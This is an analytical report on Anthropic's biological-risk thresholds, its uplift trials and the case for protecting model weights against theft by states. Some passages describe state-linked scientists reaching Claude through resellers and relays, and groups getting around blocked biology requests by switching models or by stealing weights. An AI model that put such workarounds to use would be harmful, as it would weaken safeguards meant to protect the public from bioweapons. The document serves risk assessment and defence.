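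Anthropic also searched 30 days of Claude use that it linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. The five published cases were therefore chosen from a larger set and don't show what a typical state-linked scientist does with Claude.

### Accounts instead of stolen weights

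The scientists in these cases reached Claude through accounts, resellers and relay services. Anthropic did not mention stolen weights in any of the cases. In the same document, Anthropic also reports hacking by state-backed groups that used Claude, but does not suggest that they had taken a copy of it.

The five cases partly support leaving state attackers out of the security target. Scientists who can use a model through a reseller to get help with a grant application have no reason to ask an intelligence agency to steal it. Better checks on who holds an account would have interfered with all five cases, but stronger protection for the weights would not have affected any of them.

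It also shows what a stolen copy would add. Anthropic's classifiers blocked the original request about the mosquito-borne virus and kept the bird flu researcher on weak models. With the weights of a stronger model, either group could have worked without those limits. Using other companies' models was an easier way around them, as the platform's developers had already discovered, but only if those models were as good at biology as the one the group couldn't use.

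The report mentions no stolen weights, but that is weak evidence that no state has stolen any. Anthropic found these scientists by examining traffic on its own service, and a copy running in a government laboratory would not appear in that traffic.

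## How much do AI models help people without expertise?

When Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it had two main reasons to think a model might help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. Claude was catching up with virologists on written tests, and non-experts who used Claude wrote better plans for acquiring a biological weapon than those with only the internet. In a larger trial that summer, novices worked in a real laboratory, and AI models helped them much less than experts had forecast.

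### The tests behind the decision

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers ten kinds of biological test. Most measured the models' knowledge or their ability to solve problems on a computer.

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is one of the best-known knowledge tests. Each question describes a laboratory experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks scores, the questions cover knowledge that matters for competent laboratory work and is hard to find by searching the web. Anthropic reported in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that Claude had gone within a year from scoring below world-class experts to comfortably beating them, even though the experts answered questions only in their own specialities.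 The questions are still hard for models, and Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, scored 48 percent.

The planning trial was closer to the situation Anthropic feared. Participants had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded each plan on the main steps and counted its critical failures.

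| Group | Average score | Gain over the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | About 1.7-fold |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53-fold |

Opus 4 stayed below the 2.8-fold threshold that Anthropic had set in advance. Every plan, including those written with Opus 4, still had critical failures.

The ratio depends on the internet group's score as much as on Claude. If that group had averaged 22.5 percent instead of 25 percent, the same Opus 4 score would have reached the threshold. Because scores cannot exceed 100 percent, no model could have shown more than a fourfold gain over the group's actual average.

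It is also hard to turn an average score into a chance of success, because a weapon needs every essential step to work. If there were five such steps, and each group's score were its chance of getting any one of them right, a plan would be entirely right about 0.1 percent of the time with the internet alone and about 10 percent of the time with Opus 4. But if there is one step that nobody can get right, both chances are zero and the model adds nothing. Every plan had critical failures, which fit the second case better, although someone with more than two days might have found and corrected them.

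Other researchers had run a similar experiment in 2023 and found no significant difference between plans written with and without a language model. Anthropic attributed the change in results to better models. It acknowledged that written plans are an imperfect guide to real attempts, which also depend on materials, practical skill and persistence.

### Why Anthropic applied the stricter standard anyway

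Anthropic's policy required it to show that Opus 4 fell well short of the threshold, which was difficult because the 2.53-fold gain was close to the mark of 2.8.

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 earlier in 2025, it decided that the model did not need ASL-3 but warned that its next models might. Anthropic said that applying the standard early to Opus 4 let it test and refine the protections before it needed them. It also kept the option of loosening them if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

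If Anthropic protects a model that doesn't need it, it spends money on unnecessary security and its classifiers block some legitimate biology questions. Failing to protect a model that does need it is a more serious mistake, because someone may get lasting help with a weapon. Anthropic considers this risk low-probability but high-impact, and has said that its own staff disagree about how large it is.

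A developer that insisted on laboratory evidence before acting would always be making decisions about old models. The results of the large trial appeared in February 2026, almost nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4, and by then the company had a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6.

In May 2025, Anthropic had very little laboratory evidence of its own. In a 2024 pilot, eight people attempted basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many had thought. The pilot was too small and its tasks too simple to show much more, so Anthropic helped pay for a bigger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, together with the non-profit Sentinel Bio.

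### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) evidently reports that study, since the trial it describes had the same two backers. The researchers consulted their funders on parts of the design but did not give them authority over it.

The team recruited 153 people around Boston and randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use AI models as well. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, so they were quite close to the people Anthropic's lower threshold describes.

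Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, with a stand-in virus, on five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers told them what to achieve, but participants had to find their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The organisers blocked email and messaging so that nobody could get help from another person.

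Participants in the AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4. None of the models had safety classifiers on, so they had roughly what a novice with a stolen copy would have. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main question, which the researchers had registered beforehand, was whether more people with AI than without it would finish the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

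| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who completed the study | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The small difference on the core tasks could easily be due to chance. The AI group's lead in growing cells was just short of statistically significant among all participants, and was significant among the 128 who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. No other task showed a significant difference in success or speed.

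Hong and colleagues then looked for smaller effects. They broke the four main tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the AI group succeeded than of the group without AI. They also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned in advance. They estimated that success on a typical task of this kind was 1.42 times as likely with AI, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was about an 85 percent chance that the true effect was positive. The results suggest that mid-2025 models gave novices modest help and probably didn't transform what they could do.

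But the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect on the core tasks. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish them. Subject experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12 percent for the internet group and 27 percent for the AI group. So few people in either group finished that, if AI had truly doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of producing a statistically significant result.

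Other limits make it hard to apply the results to a real attempt. The organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real group would have to obtain. Some tasks were simplified, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. These conditions probably made success more common in both groups than it would be in a real attempt. But each participant had only about 156 hours in the laboratory, roughly a month of full-time work, and could not study at home, whereas a determined group could continue for years.

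The models also date from mid-2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the trial, so participants could use them only for the last few weeks or days. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate for the best models.

### Why plans, written tests and laboratory work disagree

Claude Opus 4 was available in both trials. In one, people who used it scored two and a half times as high as people with only the internet. In the other, people who could use it and several rival models were no more likely to finish the core work. The difference between these results has several plausible explanations.

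Written tests measure how well a model answers questions written by experts, who use the right technical terms and include the relevant details. A novice facing a failed experiment may not know which details matter and may not recognise a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues saw signs of this when participants had to choose DNA fragments and materials, and the models often gave incorrect suggestions. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones.

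Written tests also leave out hands-on work, a gap that Ho and Berg (2025) examined in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Some of this work is easier to learn by watching, and both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people who had the models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

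Many participants may have used the models badly. Everyone had four hours of training beforehand, and the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40 percent of that group never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine. More practice might bring better results, but the trial is only weak evidence for this, because people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

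The time limits may also matter. In two days, a person with only a search engine has to spend much of the time finding and sorting information, so a model that does this quickly will raise the score. Over eight weeks, the same person can catch up. Both results would then be consistent with a model that mostly saves time. The faster progress on growing cells fits this explanation, although neither trial tested it directly.

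The importance of the disagreement depends on what stops most amateurs. If they usually give up because they can't work out where to begin, the planning trial is the better guide, and it is worrying that the AI group got further through the steps in the laboratory trial. If they usually fail at the lab work, the completion rates matter more.

Hong and colleagues also suggested that trained people can use a model better because they can check its answers and ask sharper questions. This supports the idea that a state with a weak weapons programme could gain more from a stolen copy than novices would.

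### What Anthropic concluded in 2026

The laboratory results did not lead Anthropic to relax its protections. Its models had improved since the trial, and its statements about the lower biological threshold became firmer in 2026. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic acts as though its models have crossed the threshold. The assessments it published with individual models are more varied:

| Date | Model | Anthropic's position on the lower threshold |
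|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out that the model had reached it |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Treats the model as having reached it |
| 30 June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Considers the help to people who otherwise lack the ability limited, with some uncertainty |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Treats the model as having reached it |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Judges that the model has reached it |
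| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Treats the model as having reached it |

A company can decide to treat a model as over the capability threshold, and safeguard it accordingly, while still unsure what the model can do. Judging that the model is over the threshold is a stronger claim, because it is a finding about the model itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 used the stronger wording, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 went back to the weaker wording three weeks later. The change may only be a difference in drafting, because Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across its tests. It released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

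The laboratory trial ended before any of the 2026 models existed, so it can neither confirm nor refute these positions. There is also no agreement on how much help a model must give to reach the threshold. Anthropic set its 2.8-fold mark for scores on written plans, but a 2.8-fold rise in the number of people who can produce a virus would be much more serious.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator thezvi noted that Anthropic's August report cites a 1.42-fold gain from a study of 2025 models, the same figure Hong and colleagues reported. He was not very worried by a gain of that size, since AI will speed up nearly all mental work. He was more concerned about a tenfold speed-up, or about people becoming able to do things they could not do at all before.

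A ratio is a poor way to measure a change in which a few people can now do something that nobody in their group could do before, because the baseline is zero. The baseline in the laboratory trial was not zero, since five people finished the core tasks using the internet but no AI. They were given a laboratory and materials, but their success still shows that AI was not essential for every novice.

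thezvi also questioned Anthropic's view that long, repeated use of a model raises the risk more than a single exchange does. He agreed that this was likely but pointed out that a group might be stuck on just one problem, which a single good answer could solve. Stolen weights would allow both kinds of help.

### From a test result to expected harm

None of these tests measures risk directly. GovAI has developed a method for turning capability tests into risk estimates. Broadly, such an estimate combines how many people might attempt an attack, how much more likely an attempt is to succeed with the model's help, and how much damage a successful attack would do. A laboratory trial can inform only the second of these, so the other two have to come from history, expert judgement and forecasts.

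As an invented example, suppose that one group a year tries to cause a pandemic, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI, and that success would kill ten million people. The expected number of deaths without AI is then 1,000 a year.

| Effect of the model | Expected deaths a year | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Success 0.74 times as likely (bottom of the trial's range) | 740 | −260 |
| Success 1.42 times as likely (central estimate) | 1,420 | +420 |
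| Success 2.62 times as likely (top of the range) | 2,620 | +1,620 |
| Success 1.42 times as likely, and five groups try each year instead of one | 7,100 | +6,100 |

The largest increase comes from more groups making an attempt, which neither the planning trial nor the laboratory trial was designed to measure. A model might encourage people to try by making the work look manageable, even if it barely improved their chance of success. In the laboratory trial, the AI group started tasks in greater numbers, but those people had already agreed to take part and were being paid.

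The example also applies the 1.42 figure too broadly, since it describes one typical task. If a project had three hard tasks and the AI model gave the same independent advantage on each, success would become almost three times as likely. The trial showed no sign of gains compounding in this way. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated a 1.32-fold gain for the three core tasks together, with a wide range of uncertainty.

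Anthropic estimates in its August report that a 1 percent annual chance of an event as harmful as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. But an estimate made by multiplying several uncertain numbers can be far too high or far too low.

As thezvi describes it, Anthropic's own estimate of the risk from novel weapons, which belong to the higher threshold, runs from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, a 400-fold range. The company put the chance that a given well-resourced group makes an attempt at 1 to 10 percent, the chance that the attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 percent, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, or it escapes, at 5 to 20 percent per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group, so the overall range would fit a world with about ten such groups. thezvi thought even 1 in 50 was too low, partly because large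 states have attempted such programmes more often than the estimated chance of an attempt implies.

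## What finding would raise the requirement to protection against states?

For Anthropic, the main finding would be that a model has reached the higher biological threshold. In version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic expected that threshold to require ASL-4 protection, and described ASL-4 security as protection against theft by state-level attackers. Its current policy recommends security at roughly RAND's SL4 for the whole industry but commits Anthropic itself to less. The company has reworded the threshold twice since March 2025 and has judged every released model to be below it.

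### Three wordings of the higher threshold

| | March 2025 | February 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | State programmes with moderate resources and expert teams | Moderately resourced groups, such as teams backed by experts | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| What the model does | Gives substantial uplift, for example by designing novel weapons, speeding up existing processes or greatly lowering technical barriers | Helps to make and use novel weapons | Stands in for a world-leading specialist in developing a novel weapon, from design to use |
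| Possible harm | Not stated | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic explains the main terms in footnotes to version 3.4 of the policy, the current text. There are perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. To judge what a team could do without the model, Anthropic assumes that the best AI models available are those of 2023. This prevents a company from arguing that its new model adds nothing because a rival's model is just as dangerous.

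Some of the changes make the threshold easier to reach. A weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19, and the team no longer has to belong to a state, so a rich terrorist group would count too.

The capability required of the model is now much higher. In 2025, a model could qualify by greatly lowering technical barriers, even if a team still needed outside experts for part of the work. Now the model has to remove the need to recruit any leading specialist. If a project had four stages that each normally need such a specialist, a model that could replace the specialist in three of them would probably have qualified in 2025. It wouldn't qualify under the current wording, because the team would still have to find a specialist for the fourth.

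The current wording also fits a state with a weak weapons programme better than one with an established programme, because an established programme may already employ the specialists the model would replace.

### Does faster work on known weapons still count?

A state that stole a model might mainly want to speed up work it already knew how to do. Anthropic named this kind of help in March 2025, but since February 2026 the higher threshold has covered only novel weapons. The lower threshold covers known weapons, but only when the model helps people with basic technical training. Help for experts working on known weapons therefore falls between the two:

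| Who gets the help | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| People with basic training | Lower threshold | Anthropic considers this alongside the higher threshold |
| Expert teams | Higher threshold in 2025, neither threshold since February 2026 | Higher threshold |

A model that helps experts with known weapons will often help novices too, so Anthropic will probably already have ASL-3 protection. But ASL-3 doesn't cover targeted theft by states, and states employ many of those experts.

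There are reasonable grounds for leaving speed out. A government that already has a biological weapon doesn't become a new source of danger when its scientists work faster. A good AI model also speeds up almost any research, so a threshold based on speed alone might apply to every strong model, including those that add little to the risk of an attack.

Speed matters more for a programme that hasn't yet succeeded. If Iraq's scientists had worked twice as fast, they might have had their crude weapons around 1988, with more than two years left to improve them before the Gulf War.

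Anthropic still worries that access to the "raw capabilities" of leading AI models could accelerate states' chemical and biological weapons programmes. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, US intelligence agencies think several states probably have active programmes. The company used this concern to explain why Claude Fable 5 launched with nearly all biology questions blocked. A state that stole the weights would have those raw capabilities, but the threshold that might require protection against such theft no longer mentions acceleration.

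### Clarification or change?

Anthropic said in its public log of policy changes that it had revised the threshold's wording in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern". Two days after the new version took effect, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic called the change a clarification of what it had always meant. It added that its past arguments for placing models below the old threshold would also work for the new one.

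ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' terms and policies, notes that Anthropic made this judgement alone and that regulators or outside reviewers might disagree. It adds that calling the change a clarification let Anthropic keep its earlier conclusions without repeating the analysis.

"Clarification" is a fairly accurate term for the change from the February wording, since Anthropic was already concerned with expert-backed teams making novel weapons, but the change from the March 2025 wording is substantial. Anthropic's reassurance about past arguments also covers only older models. Even if those models fall short under both the old and new wordings, a stronger model might meet only the old one.

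In June 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced groups. That is so close to the original 2025 threshold, which was substantial uplift to moderately resourced state programmes, that Mythos 5 might well have met it. The two descriptions aren't identical, because a well-resourced group need not be a state programme and Anthropic's summary doesn't specify what the model would help such a group do.

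The burden of proof has also changed. In 2025, Anthropic had to strengthen protection if it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, as happened with Claude Opus 4. The 2026 policy no longer requires this. Anthropic instead reports whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold, and says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will decide whether it has.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a 2026 LessWrong post, proposes that developers set warning levels below each threshold in advance. Partial evidence would be enough to trigger them. This would leave a company less room to explain away an awkward result. The post notes that Anthropic already acted on partial evidence with Fable 5, adding protections against novel weapons even though it judged the model to be below the novel-weapons threshold.

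Those protections apply to people who use Fable on Anthropic's servers. Fable and Mythos have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, so someone who stole Fable's weights would have Mythos without its safeguards. Fixed warning levels could apply to weight security too. For example, the first level might require a developer to start building SL4 protection, and a later level might require the developer to finish building it before training a stronger model.

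### How Anthropic tests help to experts

Novice trials can't show whether a model replaces a leading specialist. Anthropic uses several other kinds of test, and none of them involves making a weapon.

In expert red-teaming, specialists use a model with its safeguards removed and judge how much it would help a dangerous project. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that more than a dozen experts gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4. They found that it saved meaningful time but didn't consistently produce novel insights. It tended to suggest complicated approaches over practical ones and had trouble telling workable ideas from unworkable ones.

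Anthropic also runs trials in which people use the model to develop a full plan, and experts grade the results. For Mythos Preview, *CB Threat Models* reports that no plan both involved a high degree of help from the model and had a credible chance of being carried out. Both conditions matter because a specialist might write a workable plan without much help, and a novice might get a lot of help and still produce a useless one.

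The remaining tests are design tasks that a computer can score. For Claude Mythos 5.1, these included designing RNA sequences and predicting the properties of a viral shell used in gene therapy. Such tests are quick to repeat with each new model and don't depend on a grader's impressions, but they cover only small parts of a specialist's job.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from September 2026, agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably fell short of the higher threshold. It was less satisfied with the evidence:

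- Anthropic's conclusion depended mostly on subjective grades, possibly from fewer than ten experts, and only three had assessed help with chemical weapons.
- In the RNA task, people could spend two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the resources, so a larger budget might have raised the model's score.
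- Anthropic gave outsiders an early version of the model to test for other dangers, but reported no such check for chemical and biological risks.

The small number of experts is partly unavoidable, because few people have the expertise the model is supposed to replace. The computing budget is easier to raise, and a state that had stolen a model would be unlikely to limit itself to $50.

### The judgements so far

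| Date in 2026 | Model | Anthropic's judgement on the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not yet able to help well-resourced groups make novel weapons |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Not crossed |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 | Not crossed, but much less clear than before |
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not crossed, with some uncertainty |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Not crossed |
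| November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not crossed |

In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons as low "with substantial uncertainty", which was worse than the "very low but not negligible" rating it then gave known weapons. Its only protection specific to novel weapons was to keep monitoring what its models could do. In the August report, Anthropic again called the risk low and stressed the uncertainty, according to the financial site Webull.

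Anthropic relied heavily on Opus 5.5's similarity to Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 hadn't improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in the earlier model. Relying on the comparison is sensible if the earlier judgement was right, but it adds little independent evidence, so any mistake about Mythos 5.1 would carry over to Opus 5.5.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quoted the main biological results from its system card. Participants had 16 hours to complete a task. One of the two scenarios involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and the other involved rare-earth elements, presumably as a stand-in for chemical work.

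| Measure | Result for Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|
| Best feasibility score for any report so far | 3 out of 10 |
| Graders' estimate of the time needed to reproduce the reports without the model | 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5 |
| Bacteriophage participants who said the task was impossible in 16 hours without the model | 13 of 16 |
| Rare-earth participants who said the same | 14 of 16 |

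If a working day is eight hours and participants used all their time, the model helped them do about 120 hours of work in 16, a speed-up of about 7.5 times. The same calculation gives about four times for Opus 5.5. A gain like that might once have counted as "substantially accelerating existing processes", but to count now, the result must also be novel and workable.

The low feasibility scores are a good reason not to take the speed-up at face value, since a team hasn't saved much time if the plan it produces quickly wouldn't work. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was excellent at reviewing literature and analysing data, but cited work of only superficial relevance and mistook small variations for new ideas. Leading specialists are valuable partly because they don't make those mistakes.

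The participants also had technical problems that were not necessarily caused by the model, since some came from Anthropic's products and the way the model used tools. A well-funded thief could build better tools around a stolen copy, so these results may understate how much help the thief would get from it.

### Could the tests miss a sudden jump?

Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had probably not crossed the threshold, but complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear what result would have changed its mind. He compared the steady rise in scores to water slowly heating around a frog. He expected someone to eventually find a way around the weaknesses holding these models back, and he wasn't convinced that Anthropic's method would catch this in advance.

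Simple arithmetic gives some support to this worry. Suppose a project has five steps and succeeds only if the model gets all of them right:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 8% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

A test of individual steps would show steady progress over three generations of models, while the chance of completing the whole project rose almost tenfold. Tests of whole projects would measure that increase more directly, but they are slow and depend on a few graders. The steps in a real project aren't independent, so these numbers are only an illustration.

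Mythos 5.2 may be able to come up with new ideas in biology but lack the ability to tell which ones are good. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. A model can check a calculation as it works, but in biology it may need an experiment to find out that an idea is wrong. If the model's weakness is in judging ideas, connecting it to a fast automated laboratory might sharply improve its results without any change to the weights.

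SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* found that scores on tests relevant to biological risk had risen clearly from one generation of models to the next. Some newer models scored lower only because they refused more questions, and those refusals would do little to stop someone who stole the weights. SecureBio wants the US government to help build a testing system that could give advance warning of a jump in capability.

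Tests of released models may also understate the capabilities a thief could steal, since Anthropic sometimes has stronger unreleased models, like the one SiliconANGLE reported in August 2026. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a risk analysis of an unreleased model only if the model raises new concerns about misalignment or automated research. Dangerous biological ability alone doesn't trigger this requirement, although Anthropic may still test for it privately.

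### How certain should a company be?

A company can start building stronger security before it concludes that a model has probably crossed the threshold. The decision depends on how bad it would be to build that security unnecessarily, compared with not having it when it is needed.

Suppose, as an invented example, that protection against states costs an extra $1 billion a year, and that if a model has crossed the threshold, the risk of theft by states adds 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of a pandemic as costly as COVID-19. At the $13.8 trillion estimate that Anthropic cited, the added risk is an expected loss of $13.8 billion a year. If the new security prevented half of that loss, the benefit would be $6.9 billion a year, so the security would be worth buying if the chance that the model had crossed the threshold was above about 14 percent.

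If the added risk were only 0.01 percentage points, the benefit would be $0.69 billion, so the security wouldn't be worth its $1 billion cost even if the company were certain. The estimate of added risk therefore matters as much as the test results, and neither case supports waiting for near-certainty.

A false alarm mostly hurts the company, which has to spend more on security and slow its research, while a missed danger mostly hurts everyone else. The company therefore has a reason to demand more evidence than the public would want, even if its staff are entirely honest. This is the best argument for using outside testers and fixing triggers in advance.

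### What would count as evidence

The two kinds of evidence that come from tests help show whether a model has reached the higher threshold. Intelligence and proof of leaks could justify protection against states even if no model ever reached that threshold. The times below are rough estimates.

| Finding | Who could produce it | Time needed | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
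| Measured gains for expert teams | Developers, outside evaluators, government testers | Days for an exercise, most of a year for a large trial | Unneeded security and slower research | A thief gets the specialist its weapons team lacked |
| A novel result confirmed in safe proxy work | A laboratory working with the developer, or ordinary scientists using the model | Weeks to a year | Unneeded security, plus tighter limits on useful biology | The first convincing result might come from a weapons programme |
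| Intelligence that a state programme relies on such models | Intelligence agencies, and developers for activity on their own servers | Possibly years | Unneeded security and suspicion of innocent scientists | A secret programme improves while security stays the same |
| Proof that stolen copies spread | Developers, hosting companies, police, intelligence agencies | Days if the copy is public, perhaps never if it isn't | Money spent guarding weights when something else leaked | Small groups get an unguarded model that nobody can recall |

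#### Measured gains for expert teams

A convincing trial would give the same harmless task to three groups: competent recent PhDs with the new model, similar people with only 2023 models, and teams led by world-class specialists, also with 2023 models. If the first group clearly beat the second and matched the third, the model would be doing what the threshold describes. In the Mythos 5.2 results that Mowshowitz quotes, graders and participants instead estimated how they would have managed without the model.

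Such a trial would need a lot of people. If 10 percent of ordinary expert teams succeed without the new model and 40 percent succeed with it, then by a standard approximation a trial would need about 32 teams in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With 16 teams in each, the chance would be about 50 percent. If each team had three members, the larger trial would need almost 200 trained scientists, in addition to the leading specialists.

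The results would also be late, as they were for the large novice trial. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 between 1 September and 9 November 2026, so by the time a careful trial produced results, several newer models would have replaced the one it tested. A clearly positive result would still matter, because the newer models would probably be at least as capable.

Short exercises are easier to misread. An exercise might raise a false alarm if the team is unusually talented, or miss a real risk if the team doesn't know how to use the model. Anthropic could reduce both problems by running the same exercise with several teams and having outsiders grade the results without knowing who had used which model.

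#### A novel result confirmed in safe proxy work

A laboratory demonstration would be stronger evidence than a grader's score because it shows that an idea works. For example, a team without a leading specialist might use a model to create something that experts had thought beyond such a team, and an independent laboratory might then confirm the result. The project would have to be harmless but require the same kinds of judgement as weapons work.

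Scientists using Mythos for medical research might produce such a result without intending to. Anthropic gives vetted life-science organisations access to the model and could ask them to report projects in which it replaced an expert they would otherwise have hired. These reports would cost little to collect and might arrive sooner than the results of a formal trial.

One team's success with a model wouldn't be enough to raise the requirement, because the team might have been lucky, or might have supplied the key insight itself and given the model too much credit. A second team should be able to repeat the achievement on a different problem. Even then, the model's skill might not transfer to weapons, in which case the finding would be a false alarm.

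Repeated failure would be weaker evidence than repeated success. The model might fail because the proxy task needed equipment or data that the team lacked but a government might have.

#### Intelligence that a state programme relies on such models

A state weapons programme changing its plans because of an AI model would be stronger evidence than state-linked scientists using AI. The programme might drop its search for a scarce specialist, give a project to a much smaller team, or ask its intelligence service to steal a particular developer's weights. Use by state-linked scientists isn't enough on its own, because scientists everywhere now use AI.

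An attempted theft by a state would be especially informative because it would show that the state wanted something it couldn't get from open-weight models or from accounts opened under false names. But the motive might have nothing to do with biology, since a government could want the same weights for hacking or for its own AI industry.

Only an intelligence agency is likely to learn much about a programme's internal plans, and it might take years, as it did with the Soviet programme. An agency might also be unwilling to tell a private company what it knew, for fear of exposing its source. Governments could avoid exposing the source by telling a developer only that it should prepare for a higher class of attacker.

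False alarms happen, as the mistaken American judgement about Iraq in 2002 showed. But improving a company's security because of a false alarm would do far less damage than going to war because of one, so a company could act on weaker intelligence than a government would need for military action.

#### Proof that stolen copies spread

This finding would change the case for security even at the lower threshold, because leaked copies could reach the people ASL-3 is meant to stop. In the earlier example, a 16 percent chance of a leak was enough to make theft by a state as dangerous as theft by non-state groups.

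One confirmed leak would raise the estimate a lot, while thefts without leaks lower it slowly. A simple statistical rule, which initially treats every possible leak rate as equally likely, estimates the chance of a leak as the number of known leaks plus one, divided by the number of known thefts plus two. After five thefts and no leaks, that gives about 14 percent. Bringing the estimate down to 1 percent would take 98 thefts without a leak, and nobody is going to observe that many. The starting assumption is crude, and a good argument about how carefully states guard what they steal could justify a lower figure.

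It might also be hard to prove where a copy came from. A model that writes like Claude could have been distilled from Claude's outputs, which stronger weight security would not have prevented. If the suspect model's weights were available for download, the developer could compare them with its own. If the model were available only through a website, the developer would have to rely on its answers, and a distilled model's answers might closely resemble Claude's.

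People would probably discover a public leak within days, but they might never discover a copy passed privately to one armed group. By the time anyone had proof, the weights would already have leaked, so the new security could protect only later models.

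## Was the line set by the risk or by what a company could achieve?

The answer differs between the two biological thresholds. At the lower threshold, Anthropic's view of the risk largely explains why it leaves out state attackers, since it recommends no stronger security even for the whole industry. At the higher threshold, Anthropic thinks the risk probably calls for protection against most state operations. But in February 2026 it stopped promising to provide that protection, mainly because it doubts that one company can.

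Anthropic's reason for drawing the line between non-state and state attackers affects what would move it. If Anthropic based the line on risk, stronger evidence of danger should lead to better security, but if it based the line on what it could achieve, the danger could grow a great deal without any change in the company's promises.

### What Anthropic has said about feasibility

Cost is partly a question of risk and partly a question of what a company could achieve. A state might gain so little from a model that even cheap protection against it would be a waste, and the decision not to protect the model would then be purely a judgement about risk. At the other extreme, a company might think protection well worth its price but be unable to build it. Between these extremes, the company faces an ordinary trade-off and would buy the protection if it were cheaper.

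In its 2025 policy (version 2.2), Anthropic said it had weighed the risks and benefits of developing advanced models and believed its safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". This could mean that Anthropic chose the safeguards because they were achievable, or that it chose them for other reasons and thought it could meet them. The statement covered all the safeguards in the policy, including the ASL-4 security standard against state attackers, which Anthropic hadn't yet defined.

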